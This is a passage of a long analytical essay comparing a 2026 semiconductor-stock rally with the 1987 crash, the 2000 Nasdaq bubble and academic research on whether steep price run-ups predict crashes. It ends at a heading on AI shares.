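In the spring of 1987, bonds began to fall while shares kept rising. According to SafeHaven, the price of 30-year US government bonds fell 14% in ten weeks, starting about five months before shares peaked. The ten-year yield later reached about 10%. AdvisorAnalyst's *The 1987 crash* puts the price of shares at 14 to 15 times annual profits, which was not high by later standards. But at 14 times profits, $100 of shares earned about $7 a year, while $100 of ten-year government bonds paid $10 a year in interest. This did not prove that shares were too expensive, because profits could grow while the interest was fixed, but each rise in yields increased the profit growth needed to justify share prices.

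Shares and yields also rose together in the spring of 2026, although the ten-year yield was then less than half as high.

The market fell unevenly from its August peak, and in early October the S&P 500 rebounded to within 2.6% of its record. In the week before the crash, the Dow lost 3.8% on Wednesday and 2.4% on Thursday, then fell again on Friday 16 October to close at 2,246. The S&P 500 ended that Friday below its 200-day average, according to See It Market. The market was no longer stretched by Hartnett's measure when the crash came. Investors who used a fall below the average as their signal to sell got it at the end of the last session before the crash.

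### Portfolio insurance and Black Monday

Many pension funds thought that they could limit their losses through portfolio insurance. Despite the name, nobody sold them a policy. It was a rule for selling shares as prices fell and buying them back as prices rose, so that the fund would never drop below a chosen minimum, or floor. One simple version sets the amount held in shares as

E = m × (V − F)

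where V is the value of the fund, F is the floor and m is a fixed multiple.

For example, a fund worth $100 million with a floor of $80 million and a multiple of 4 holds 4 × 20, or $80 million, in shares and the other $20 million in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, the fund loses $8 million and is worth $92 million. Under the formula, it can now hold only 4 × 12, or $48 million, in shares. It still has $72 million, so it must sell $24 million, a third of its shares. If those sales help push prices down by another 5%, it has to sell about $7 million more.

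The rule works for a single fund whose trades are too small to move the market. When many large funds follow it, they all try to sell at the same time, and each round of selling triggers the next. The rule also requires prices to fall gradually enough for the fund to trade on the way down. If the price jumps straight to a much lower level, the fund sells too late.

Most of these funds sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because this was faster and cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares. Their sales pushed the price of futures below the value of the shares. Other traders then bought the cheap futures and sold the shares, hoping to profit from the difference. This spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock exchange in New York.

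On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 508 points, or 22.6%, to 1,738. This was its largest one-day percentage loss, and Bach (2017) found that the record still stood thirty years later. The drop nearly equalled the combined fall of the two worst days of October 1929. By Financial Advisor's count, the Dow lost more than 22.6% in only ten calendar years of the 115 to 2016.

*10 Biggest US Stock Market Bubbles Ranked* describes a consensus that portfolio insurance made the selling far worse than the news justified. Portfolio insurance can hardly be the whole cause, because share prices also plunged that month in countries where few investors used it. Rising bond yields had given investors a reason to sell, and portfolio insurance helps explain why so much of the New York selling came on one day.

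### The recovery

On Black Monday, the Dow closed 36% below its August peak. Some lists of crashes give the 1987 fall as 23%, which counts only that one day. Before trading began on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve said it was ready to supply the financial system with cash. It pushed short-term interest rates down, and banks kept lending to the brokers and traders who needed money to settle their losses. Bond yields also dropped as frightened investors moved into government debt, which eased one of the pressures that had built up before the crash.

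No recession followed in 1988. Detrick, of the research firm LPL, notes that the Dow finished 1987 about 2% higher than it had started. It regained its August peak within two years. The exchanges later introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall. The halts give buyers time to appear, but they don't address the reasons investors are selling.

### What a reading could have told an investor

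The Dow was slightly more stretched in 1987 than in 1929, but it fell much less and recovered much faster after the 1987 peak. An investor could not have used a reading of about 20% to predict which kind of aftermath would follow. Estimates for two earlier dates, made by the same method, make the readings at the peaks seem even less unusual.

| Date | Dow | Distance from 200-day average | What followed |
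|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 1928 | 293 | 27% | Up 30% by September 1929, then down to 199 by November |
| 3 September 1929 | 381 | 18% | Down 48% in ten weeks and 89% by July 1932 |
| 3 November 1982 | 1,065 | 25% | Up 156% by August 1987 |
| 25 August 1987 | 2,722 | 21% | Down 36% in eight weeks; new high within two years |

The 1920s boom produced a higher reading in November 1928, nine months before its peak, than at the peak. The earlier reading still had some use as a signal to sell. An investor who sold then missed a 30% gain but, if he had stayed out, could have bought back a year later at a third below his selling price. An investor who sold on the similar reading in November 1982 got out less than three months into a five-year rise. Even after Black Monday, the Dow was 63% above his selling price.

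Smaller gaps were common in the 1990s. The S&P 500 stood 14% above its average by mid-1995 and was often more than 15% above it later in the decade, according to The Reformed Broker's *How high above the 200-day can the S&P 500 get?* (2020). The index paused after these gaps and then rose to new highs. An investor in 1995 who knew only about 1929 and 1987 could have mistaken an early stage of the boom for its end.

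Other measures gave a stronger warning in 1987. StockCharts' *1987 And Now* used a slower momentum gauge, based on the gap between a short and a long moving average, and found it at a record high that August. However, the gauge did not account for bond yields or portfolio insurance.

The 200-day average is also a poor guide to how far prices may fall. A return to the average would have meant a fall of 15% from the 1929 peak and 18% from the 1987 peak. The Dow actually fell almost six times as far after the 1929 peak and twice as far after the 1987 peak. The SOX would have to fall 38% to return to its average, and it too could fall further.

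An investor would have needed to look beyond share prices to tell 1929 from 1987 in advance, at how much people had borrowed, how easily banks could fail, and what the Federal Reserve would do in a panic. Borrowing and the weakness of banks were at least partly visible at the time. The Fed's response probably mattered most, but investors could only guess what it would be.

### The 2014 chart that promised another 1929

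In early 2014 a chart spread through the financial press that seemed to show the Dow repeating its path to the 1929 crash. It laid the Dow since July 2012 over the Dow of 1928 and 1929. The two lines rose in almost the same pattern, and the older one plunged just after the point the newer one had reached.

The two lines looked alike largely because their scales differed, as Fisher Investments' *Five Reasons a Scary, Viral Chart Is Misleading* showed. The older line began on 20 February 1928 with the Dow at about 191 and peaked at 381, nearly double. The newer one began on 2 July 2012 at about 12,870 and had reached 16,577 by the end of 2013, a gain of 29%. Drawn on one scale from the same starting point, the lines look clearly different.

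The maker of the chart avoided this by giving each line its own vertical axis. On any chart, the height of a price P is

h = (P − L) / (U − L)

where L is the price at the bottom of the axis and U the price at the top. A person who chooses L and U separately for each line can make both start at the bottom and peak at the top, however different the gains. The wiggles in between need not match, but two rising lines with the same start and finish already look a good deal alike.

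The choice of axes also undermines the forecast. If the axes line up the starts and the peaks exactly, the Dow's low of about 199 in November 1929 is only 4% of the way up the chart, which corresponds to about 13,000 on the modern axis. On that axis, the chart therefore implied a fall of 21%, less than half the Dow's 48% fall that made the comparison frightening.

The resemblance also depended on the choice of dates. July 2012 marked neither the start of a bull market nor the end of a setback, and when Fisher Investments plotted all of 1928 and 1929 instead, the resemblance broke down again. Anyone who tries enough starting dates and scales will find a match for almost any period. In 2010 a similar comparison had linked the S&P 500 to the crash of 1937–38, and in 2016 traders shared another that matched 2016 with 1987.

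No crash came in 2014. The Dow was near 16,000 when Fisher Investments made its criticism and above 23,000 by October 2017. The firm had also treated the chart's popularity as a sign that prices would keep rising, arguing that people near the top of a boom usually look for excuses to be optimistic. Prices did rise, but one popular chart is weak evidence for that rule too.

This trick does not work with the distance from the 200-day average, which is a percentage and has no axis to stretch. At the end of 2013 the Dow was about 9% above its average, half the reading of September 1929. But Hartnett's comparison shares the chart's other weakness, that someone has to choose the past episodes. Goetzmann warns that bubbles are so rare that their history can mislead, and a few famous crashes are easier to remember than the many steep rises that ended without one.

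Morningstar's *What Black Monday taught us* recounts that in the autumn of 1987, a few traders overlaid a chart of that year's prices on one from 1929, adjusted the scales, and bet on a fall. They made money when the market crashed in October. If prices had kept following the 1929 pattern, the Dow would have lost nearly 90% by the middle of 1990. Instead, it had passed its 1987 peak by then.

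## The Nasdaq and the chip index in 2000

The Nasdaq Composite was far broader than the Dow or the SOX. Nearly 4,800 companies were listed on the exchange at the end of 2000, according to Mondo Visione. Larger companies had more weight in the index, and most of the largest were in technology. The index peaked at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000 and then lost 78%. Hartnett's reading of 55% for that peak is accurate, but he left a closer precedent out of his headline. The SOX peaked in the same month, about twice as far from its average as it was in May 2026.

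### How the Nasdaq reached 55%

The steepest part of the boom was short. According to Encyclopedia.pub's *Closing Milestones of the NASDAQ Composite*, the Nasdaq first closed above 3,000 on 3 November 1999, above 4,000 on 29 December and above 5,000 on 9 March 2000. Month-end closes in the *NASDAQ Composite Index* series from FRED, the Federal Reserve's public database, allow the same kind of estimate as for the Dow.

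| Date | Nasdaq Composite | Distance from 200-day average (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 1999 | 2,966 | 15% |
| 30 November 1999 | 3,336 | 25% |
| 31 December 1999 | 4,069 | 45% |
| 31 January 2000 | 3,940 | 33% |
| 29 February 2000 | 4,697 | 49% |
| 10 March 2000 | 5,049 | 56% |

The estimate for the peak is within a point of Hartnett's figure. The rest of the table contradicts press coverage of his note, which said the Nasdaq stayed more than 50% above its average for several months before it fell. At the end of 1999, the index would have had to close at about 4,210 to be 50% above its average. It did not close that high until 21 January, and by then the average had risen enough to require about 4,370. The Nasdaq seems to have first passed 50% around 1 March, and it stayed there for less than two weeks.

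The measure worked better here than in 1720 or 1929, because the Nasdaq's most extreme reading came in the final days of the rise.

The Federal Reserve supplied some of the money behind that rise. Sosnick (2026), in *Is This Party Like 1999?*, recalls that the Fed flooded the financial system with cash as a precaution because many people feared that computers would fail when the date changed to 2000. The Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's largest companies outside finance, rose 70% from about 2,400 in October 1999 and then gained nearly another 20%. Sosnick points out that chip shares gained 70% in 2026 without such help, while investors were giving up hope of interest-rate cuts.

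Most other shares were not part of the rally. Between 3 November and the peak, the Nasdaq rose 67%, the S&P 500 rose 3% and the Dow fell 6%, according to a newspaper column quoted in The Irrelevant Investor's *Today in market history, 2000*. Qualcomm, which designs chips for mobile phones, gained 2,619% in 1999, while Coca-Cola lost 13% and Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway lost 20%.

### The fall and the fifteen years after it

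The Nasdaq closed above 5,000 on only two days in March 2000 (Fortune, 2015). It drifted down at first, then dropped 9.67% on 14 April, according to Crossing Wall Street's *The Nasdaq Plunge 15 Years On* (2015). A partial recovery over the summer persuaded many investors that the worst had passed. By the end of December the index was at 2,470.52, less than half its peak.

The Nasdaq reached its low of 1,114.11 on 9 October 2002. Between the March 2000 peak and that date, the S&P 500 fell 44% and the Dow 27%, according to AP (2013). The Nasdaq fell more than twice as far as the drop of about 35% that would have returned it from its peak to its 200-day average.

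After falling 78%, the Nasdaq had to rise to about four and a half times its low to regain its 2000 peak. It did so on 23 April 2015, when it closed at 5,056.06. Its investors had still not recovered their purchasing power, because matching the 2000 peak after inflation would have required a level of about 7,000, according to Fortune.

### The SOX was about twice as stretched in 2000

The SOX began on 1 December 1993, according to Nasdaq's *PHLX Semiconductor*, so it had more than six years of history by March 2000. Jonathan Krinsky, chief market technician at the broker BTIG, has said that the index was more than 100% above its 200-day average that month.

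Published figures allow a rough check. The ratio of the SOX to the S&P 500 peaked at 0.9553 in March 2000, according to Bespoke's *Semis in Uncharted Territory*. The S&P 500 closed at 1,395 on 10 March, which would put the SOX at about 1,333. Meisler (2026), looking back at the old charts in *Liftoff or Top?*, found that the chip index took off from around 500 in late 1999 and nearly doubled in the last six weeks before the top, so it must have been near 700 in late January.

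Suppose the SOX stood at 500 from late May to the end of October 1999, climbed in a straight line to 700 by late January, and then climbed in another straight line to 1,333. Those stretches cover about 109, 62 and 29 trading days, with mean prices of 500, 600 and 1,016. The average is then

(109 × 500 + 62 × 600 + 29 × 1,016) / 200 ≈ 606

and the distance from it is 1,333 / 606 − 1, or about 120%. The exact figure depends on the path, but Krinsky's claim has room to spare. For the reading to fall below 100%, the SOX would have had to average more than 610 through the summer and early autumn, well above the level from which Meisler saw it take off.

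So the claim that only two readings since 1700 match that of May 2026 is wrong for the SOX, the index it describes. Hartnett's table may contain only two comparable peaks, but the SOX's 2000 peak would rank first in it, above France at 73%. Another widely repeated record, for the SOXX fund, has a similar flaw. On 6 May 2026, *SOXX semiconductor ETF hits record 60% above 200-day average* (Cingari, 2026) reported the largest gap since the fund's creation, but the fund dates from 2001, after the peak that would have exceeded that record.

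The missing row adds another precedent with a reading above 60%. This makes the 2026 reading less rare but no more reassuring, because that precedent also ended in a collapse. Krinsky says in iTiger's *Top-Performing Nasdaq Stocks Are Partying Like They Did near the Peak* that the SOX lost 84% between 2000 and 2002, and according to ByteTree it did not reach a new high for 17 years. However, a fair count would also include the index's high readings of 1995 and 2024.

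On the straight-line path above, the SOX would have passed 62% around 10 February 2000, at roughly 880. An investor who sold then would have missed a further 50% gain over the next month, but the index later fell to about a quarter of his selling price.

The two rallies are also alike over a longer period. The SOX has risen by more than 230% in 14 months only twice, from December 1998 to February 2000 and from April 2025 to June 2026, according to a count by the market analyst Charlie Bilello that Kass (2026) reproduced in *Semis Overbought*. Bilello published the count on the last day of the second period, and a threshold chosen to fit the latest rally will always produce a short list. Still, the 2026 rally has more in common with the chip rally of 2000 than with Paris in 1720. Meisler noted that the SOX made a series of higher lows in 1999 but fell nearly 20% in early 2026 before its final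 climb.

### A sector against a whole market

Most famous market peaks were in broad indices, while the SOX covers one industry. NASDAQ OMX BX, an American exchange, classed it as "narrow-based" for regulatory purposes in its *Form 19b-4(e)*. A narrow index reaches extreme readings more often, and not only because of the higher volatility discussed earlier.

The distance of a whole market from its average is a weighted mean of the distances of its parts:

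D(market) = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + …

where each weight w is that sector's share of the market's average value over the 200 days. ByteTree's figures for 2026 show how much the averaging hides. If the $14.6 trillion of chip stocks in the $65 trillion S&P 500 stood 65% above their average, that average was about $8.8 trillion. Suppose that all the other companies together stood 3% above theirs. The whole market would then be only 12% above its average, even though more than a fifth of it was in an extraordinary boom. For the whole market to reach 62%, nearly every large industry would have to boom at once.

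A search through three centuries of broad indices will therefore find few matches for a booming sector, even if booming sectors are fairly common. In the same week of 2000, the reading was about 120% for chip shares and 55% for the Nasdaq, while the S&P 500 had barely risen in four months.

The choice of sector adds to the problem. Nobody in May 2026 picked the chip industry at random; people were writing about it because it had risen so fast. Suppose a market has 50 industry groups and each has a 1% chance of an extreme reading in any given year. If the groups moved independently, the chance that at least one would have such a reading is

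1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Real industries tend to rise and fall together, so the true figure would be lower but still far above 1%. A fair test of rarity would compare the SOX with other industries during their booms, such as railways, radio or biotechnology, or with its own past.

France in 1720 is the odd case in this respect: with only Law's company behind it, the French row is narrower than the SOX.

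### Chip profits at the peak and a year later

Some technology companies were profitable in 2000, and chip makers had record sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association reported that worldwide chip sales rose 37% that year to $204 billion, and flash memory sales more than doubled (CIOL, 2001). Intel, the largest chip company, earned $10.5 billion on revenue of $33.7 billion.

Investors paid high prices for growth. A San Francisco fund manager interviewed by Fortune (2015) remembered many fast-growing companies selling at 200 or 300 times the next year's earnings. Intel was much cheaper relative to its earnings, with a market value that reached about $500 billion in August 2000, or 48 times that year's profit. This was still expensive for such a large company, though investors could defend the price if profits kept growing.

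Intel's revenue fell 21% in 2001 and its net income fell 88%, to $1.3 billion, according to Intel's *2001 Annual Report*. At their August 2000 price, its shares would have cost nearly 400 times its 2001 net income. Costs of past acquisitions explain part of the decline, but profit before those costs also fell, from $12.1 billion to $3.6 billion. That $8.5 billion drop was larger than the $7.2 billion fall in revenue because a chip factory costs almost as much to run at half capacity, and because Intel's profit in 2000 had included large gains on its holdings of other technology shares.

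Sales also fell across the whole industry. Vision Systems Design (2001) reported that sales in September 2001 were 44.6% lower than a year earlier. Sales for the full year were $139 billion, less than in 1999, so the decline wiped out all the growth of 2000. The research firm Gartner, which counts sales differently, found a 33% drop and called it the sharpest in the industry's history, according to CIOL (2001). Only one of the 49 product categories in a survey reproduced by Connors (2002) grew.

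Stocks of unsold parts made chip orders fall much more than final demand. Suppose a maker of network switches uses 100 chips a month and keeps two months' supply, or 200 chips. Its sales rise by 20%, so it now uses 120 chips a month and wants 240 in stock. That month it orders 160 chips, 120 to use and 40 to add to the stock. If its sales then fall back, it needs 100 chips and can take 40 of them from the stock, so it orders 60. A 17% fall in the customer's sales has cut the chip maker's orders by 63%.

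Something like this happened from late 2000. The industry association's president said the "inventory correction" began in the fourth quarter, and an analyst told Computerworld (2001) that the surplus was worst in chips for mobile phones and network equipment. Intel also said in its report that companies had built parts of the high-tech infrastructure before there was demand for them.

The SOX also includes the companies that make chipmaking machines, which are one step further from the final customer. Semiconductor Digest (2002) reported that their sales fell 41% in 2001, from $47.7 billion to $28.1 billion, after what their trade association called the greatest growth year on record. New orders in the last quarter were 67% lower than a year earlier, according to Electronics Online's *Chip equipment sales fall*.

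Share prices began to fall long before orders did. Chip sales kept growing for months after the March peak, and by the end of 2000 the Nasdaq had already halved. Forecasters took even longer to adjust. The industry association had predicted 22% growth for 2001. As late as May 2001, the body that compiles the industry's sales statistics expected sales of $177 billion for the year (The Register, 2001), $38 billion more than the companies sold.

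Forward price-earnings ratios in 2000 were based on profits that companies did not go on to earn. A ratio of 30 becomes 60 if profits are half of what analysts expected. Chip profits swing so much that the shares can look cheapest near the top of the cycle, which also matters for valuations in 2026.

### Was the Nasdaq a bubble?

The collapse does not prove that prices were irrational in March 2000, since investors could have made a reasonable bet and lost. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi made a similar argument in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006), that uncertainty about growth can raise the value of a share.

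The formula used earlier for Law's company, P = d / (r − g), shows why. Take a dividend of $1 and a required return of 10%. If investors know that the dividend will grow by 5% a year, the share is worth $20. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the share will be worth either $12.50 or $50, so its price is the average, $31.25. Expected growth is 5% in both cases, but uncertainty raises the price by 56%. If investors then learn that growth will be 2%, the price falls by 60%, even though they had valued the share correctly given what they knew.

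In Pástor and Veronesi's full model, high growth lasts only for a limited time. They found that the uncertainty needed to justify the Nasdaq's price on 10 March 2000 would also produce share-price swings about as large as the actual ones. This supports their account, because the model explains the high prices and the high volatility together. But the result shows only that the price could have been rational.

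In *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003), Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler described share prices that uncertainty cannot explain. They studied companies that had sold the public a small part of a subsidiary. On 2 March 2000, the network company 3Com sold 5% of Palm, which made handheld computers, and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed that day at $95, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $142, but it closed at $82. Investors were in effect giving the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with plenty of cash, a negative value.

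Whatever Palm's prospects were, buyers could have bought the same stake in Palm for less through 3Com. Professional traders would normally borrow the more expensive share and sell it until the gap closed, but few Palm shares were available to borrow. Like the fund premiums of 1929, the case proves that some buyers were overpaying just before the peak. Lamont and Thaler found only a handful of such cases, so it can't be used to judge how overpriced the whole index was.

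Other researchers look for bubbles in how prices move over time. The Nasdaq rose fivefold in the five years to 2000, or 38% a year, and doubled in the final year. *The Illusion of the Perpetual Money Machine* (2012) defines a bubble by this kind of acceleration. But prices can also accelerate because the news keeps improving, so the definition assumes much of what is in dispute.

A more formal approach estimates the equation

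pₜ − pₜ₋₁ = a + b·pₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where p is the logarithm of the price and e is random news. If b is zero, the price follows a random walk. If b is above zero, each rise makes the next one larger, and economists call the path explosive. Phillips, Wu and Yu applied a test of this kind in 2011 and dated the start of the Nasdaq bubble to July 1995, according to *Dissecting the dot-com bubble in the 1990s NASDAQ* (2022). An earlier study had rejected a bubble, using a method suited to lasting departures from fundamental value and not to temporary ones.

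It is hard to accept that shares became too expensive in 1995. The Nasdaq was near 1,000 then, and it was still above that level at its 2002 low.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, explain how such tests can go wrong. When companies adopt an important new technology, their profits may grow faster for some years before growth slows. Investors who foresee this will push up prices at an accelerating rate, even without a bubble. The team ran a widely used later version of the test on simulated markets of this kind. It should have raised a false alarm in 5% of the simulations, but it did so in 93% of them when applied to prices and in all of them when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends.

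They then estimated how the Nasdaq had moved with technology investment, productivity and patents between 1975 and 1990, and removed the part of later prices explained by that relationship. Without the adjustment, the test found explosive growth in May 1996 and from November 1999 to March 2000. With it, the test found explosive growth only from December 1999 to March 2000, and the evidence was modest, significant at the 10% level but not at the stricter 5% level. The result disappeared when they ended the estimation period in 1988 or 1992, or when they used technology data from three or six months earlier. But the method probably understates any bubble, because a share boom encourages companies to invest and to file patents.

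The dates of this narrower bubble match the months in which the Nasdaq went from about 25% to 55% above its average. Yet an investor who bought at the end of November 1999, just before the bubble began, still lost two-thirds of his money by October 2002. Either prices were already too high when he bought and the adjusted test failed to detect it, or much of the loss came from the later collapse in orders and profits.

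## Research on whether steep rises predict crashes

The booms of 1720, 1929, 1987 and 2000 all ended in crashes, so they cannot show how often a steep rise ends that way. Eugene Fama, a Chicago economist who shared the 2013 Nobel prize for work on asset prices, doubts that anyone can tell in advance whether a rise will end in a crash. He defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". In a 2016 interview he argued that anyone who calls something a bubble must be able to predict its end, and that every test people had tried had failed.

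Fama's favorite example is Robert Shiller, who shared the prize with him. Shiller drew attention to high American share prices in December 1996, and prices then doubled before they fell. Fama's standard for a bubble is demanding. He would not use the term for share prices that are far higher than profits justify but fall slowly and irregularly.

### Forty industry run-ups

In *Bubbles for Fama* (2017), Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested whether steep price rises predict crashes. They sorted American companies into 48 industries and followed each industry's monthly returns from 1926 to March 2014. They defined a run-up as a return of at least 100% over two years that also beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. The industry also needed a return of at least 50% over five years, which excluded industries that were only recovering from a slump. They recorded the first month in which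 an industry qualified, then ignored that industry for two years to avoid counting one long boom many times.

They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the two years after that month. Of the 40 run-ups they found, 21 (53%) ended in a crash. The chance of a crash in any two-year period, whatever came before, was 14%. In 17 of the 21 crashes, the industry lost at least a fifth of its value in a single month.

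The chance of a crash rose with the size of the run-up. As a check, Greenwood and colleagues repeated the analysis on broader sectors in other countries, using data from 1985 to 2014.

| Minimum two-year return and lead over the market | US run-ups | US run-ups that crashed | Foreign run-ups that crashed | Average US return over the next two years, minus Treasury bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 36% | 11% |
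| 75% | 77 | 36% | 42% | 0% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 50% | −10% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 53% | −30% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 67% | −28% |

The foreign figures partly reflect how common crashes were abroad, where 24% of all two-year periods included one. A run-up of 100% doubled the risk there and nearly quadrupled it in the United States.

Each row of the table includes the larger run-ups in the rows below it. Of the 40 American run-ups that reached 100%, about 21 later reached 125%, and 16 of those crashed. That leaves about five crashes among the 19 that did not reach 125%. The subtraction is approximate because the two-year window starts later for the higher threshold, but most of the crashes seem to come from run-ups that keep going. An investor whose industry has just reached 100% cannot know whether it will keep rising.

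The chance of further big gains did not rise with the chance of a crash. Only 18% of the American run-ups of 100% went on to beat Treasury bills by 40% or more over the next two years, and the share was even lower for larger run-ups.

### Why average returns were not reliably low

On average returns, Fama was mostly right. The 21 industries that crashed returned an average of −42% over the next two years, and the other 19 returned 46%. For all 40 together, the average is

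(21 × −42 + 19 × 46) / 40 ≈ 0%

The whole market also returned about 0% over the same periods, so an investor who sold each industry after its run-up and bought the rest of the market would have gained nothing on average. Some industries kept rising, such as computer software, which qualified as a run-up in August 1978 and then returned another 128% in two years.

The comparison with cash is less favorable to Fama. In the two years after a run-up, industries earned an average of 10 percentage points less than Treasury bills. The standard error was about 11 points, so Greenwood and colleagues could not distinguish this from zero. But over all two-year periods, industries beat Treasury bills by an average of 21 points. Compared with that average, returns after a run-up were about 31 points lower, a gap of nearly three standard errors. Most of the gap came from the market as a whole, since industries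 tend to have run-ups when all shares are expensive. Investors could therefore learn little from a run-up about whether to swap one industry for another, but more about whether to own shares at all.

Crashes were also hard to time. In the 21 cases that crashed, prices peaked six months after the industry first qualified, on average, and rose another 30% in that time. Computer hardware qualified in March 1999 and gained 113% in the next 17 months before losing 68%. A short seller, who borrows shares and sells them in the hope of buying them back for less, would have lost more than the value of the original sale before the crash. Electronic equipment, the industry that included chip makers, qualified in December 1999 and rose for only three months, gaining 31%, before losing 75%.

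### Which run-ups crashed

Fama looked only at past prices. Greenwood and colleagues also compared other things an investor could have known in the month the industry qualified.

| Average at the time of the run-up | Crashed | Did not crash |
|---|---|---|
| One-year change in volatility rank among all shares | Up 9 points | Down 3 points |
| Companies that had issued at least 5% new shares in a year | 34% | 22% |
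| Extra return of newer companies over older ones | 5% | −2% |
| Market price relative to ten years' average profits | 25.5 | 19.1 |
| Acceleration | 123 points | 91 points |
| Annual sales growth | 29% | 23% |
| Trading volume rank among all shares | 67 | 70 |

Acceleration is the two-year return minus the first-year return. If a share rises from 100 to 150 in the first year and to 250 in the second, its acceleration is 150% − 50%, or 100 percentage points. If it rises to 230 in the first year and to 250 in the second, the two-year return is the same but the acceleration is only 20 points.

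The last two rows of the table, trading volume and sales growth, do not help distinguish the groups. Trading was heavy in nearly all the run-ups, and the difference in sales growth could easily be due to chance. Industries that doubled relative to the market nearly always had fast-growing sales, so such growth is weak evidence that a crash won't follow.

With eleven features tested on only 40 episodes, some differences would appear by chance. After the strictest correction for this, acceleration, rising volatility and larger gains by newer companies still separated the two groups. Most of the features also separated the groups abroad, although many of the foreign run-ups belonged to the same worldwide booms.

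The study found that rising volatility preceded crashes, which supports Hartnett's colleagues on the derivatives team and makes the "collapsing" volatility on his list a poor warning sign. Its result on acceleration gives some support to his own measure, distance from the 200-day average, because both are large when most of a gain is recent. That support covers only industries that have already doubled against the market, not high readings during a recovery from a slump, as in November 1982.

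It is less certain whether investors could have made money from these features. Greenwood and colleagues found it virtually impossible to beat the market over one year by selling after a run-up. Over two years or more, selling when several warning features were present did pay, especially for investors who moved into cash. But the researchers tested these rules on the same episodes they had used to identify the features, and an investor in 1928 or 1999 would not have known which features to look for.

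### National markets that doubled

Goetzmann studied a similar question for whole countries' share markets, and his results were much more reassuring. He collected annual returns, mostly adjusted for inflation, for 41 markets between 1900 and 2014, including markets that war or revolution had wiped out, which many histories omit. He then looked at what happened after a market doubled.

| | Doubled in one year | Doubled in three years | All years |
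|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 58 | 346 | 3,514 |
| Halved in the next year | 6.9% | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| Down by at least half after five years | 17.2% | 9.8% | 8.5% |
| At least doubled again after five years | 22.4% | 16.5% | 16.9% |

A market that had doubled in a year was more likely to double again than to halve within the next five years. For markets that took three years to double, as the American market did before 1929 and 2000, the risk of halving was barely above normal. Goetzmann concluded that bubbles are the minority of booms that go bad.

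The five-year figures understate the danger because they compare only the start and the end of the period. By the end of 1931, American shares had fallen to 40% of their 1928 value, after inflation and with dividends included. They recovered to 64% by the end of 1933, so Goetzmann's method does not count the worst crash in American history as a halving. It also leaves out the dot-com crash, because his three-year boom ends in 1997 and the market was only 15% lower five years later.

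In his table of the 58 one-year doublings, ten markets (17%) stood at half their starting value or less at the end of the fifth year. Another six, including Finland after 1999, had fallen that far at an earlier year-end and then partly recovered. Counting them raises the share to 28%.

A large gap still remains between Goetzmann's figures and the 53% for American industries. Part of it comes from differing definitions of a crash. If a market rises another 50% and then falls 45%, Greenwood and colleagues count a crash, but the market ends only 17.5% below where it started (1.5 × 0.55 = 0.825). The rest is probably because a whole market usually swings less than a single industry. The SOX covers a single industry, so the industry study is the better guide to it.

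### The error of studying only crashes

Goetzmann's counts also show how financial history can mislead people even when every statement in it is true. Ten of his 58 doublings ended with the market down by at least half after five years. Suppose popular histories describe eight of those ten, because crashes make good stories, but only two of the other 48. Their readers would conclude that 80% of booms end badly, when the true figure is 17%.

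The same mistake can make a warning sign look far more accurate than it is. Suppose an investor checks how far each of the 58 markets stood above its 200-day average, and gets these invented results:

| | More than 35% above average | 35% or less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later halved | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Did not halve | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Total | 27 | 31 | 58 |

Nine of the 27 markets with a high reading later halved, or one in three. Only one of the 31 markets with lower readings did, so a high reading does suggest greater risk. A list of crashes makes the sign look much more reliable than it is, because nine of the ten markets that halved had high readings, but the list leaves out the 18 markets that had high readings and did not halve.

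Hartnett's table of past peaks corresponds to the top row. It gives the readings for markets that collapsed, including the average of 35%, but not how often markets reached equally high readings and then kept rising or moved sideways. Without that count, nobody can calculate the probability of a crash from a reading of 62%.

Greenwood and colleagues avoided most of this problem by selecting episodes by their price rise alone, then checking what followed. Some hindsight remains, because they justified the 100% threshold partly by noting that it captured most of the booms historians already called bubbles.

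### Tests for explosive prices

Econometricians have tried to detect bubbles from the shape of the price path. They use the equation given earlier for the Nasdaq, in which the change in the logarithm of a price depends on its current level through a coefficient b. If b is above zero, the price tends to rise faster as it gets higher. Suppose b is 0.05 a month and a price at its starting level would tend not to change. A log price 0.10 above that level then tends to rise by 0.005 in the next month, or about 0.5%. At 0.60 above, it tends to rise by 0.03, or about 3%.

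The most widely used version is by Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu, who published it in 2015. It works as follows:

1. Take a stretch of past prices, estimate b, and divide the estimate by its standard error. A large positive result means that the growth looks explosive even after allowing for noise.
2. Repeat this for every possible start and end date, subject to a minimum length. Chen and colleagues, with 611 months of Nasdaq data, used a minimum of 50 months.
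3. Keep the largest result and compare it with the largest results from thousands of simulated random walks. If it is higher than 95% of them, a random walk is an unlikely explanation.
4. To date the episode, find the largest result among all stretches that end in a given month. The explosive period begins when this number rises above its critical value and ends when it drops back.

Trying many start dates matters because a long sample may contain both a boom and its collapse, which together can look like ordinary ups and downs. The boom then shows up only in a period that ends before the fall.

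The test and the 200-day average can easily give different results. A price that compounds at 0.53% a day ends about 62% above its average, but its percentage growth never changes, so b is zero and the test does not detect explosive growth. In the example with b at 0.05, growth is explosive from the start, even though a price only 10% above its starting level cannot be far from its average. The test can therefore give an earlier signal, sometimes much too early, as with the 1995 dates for the start of the Nasdaq bubble.

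Neither method can settle whether prices are justified. Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that such a test can identify explosive prices but cannot prove that investors are irrational. They recommend using it alongside estimates of future profits and analyzing chips, data centers and software separately.

### What the tests find in AI shares

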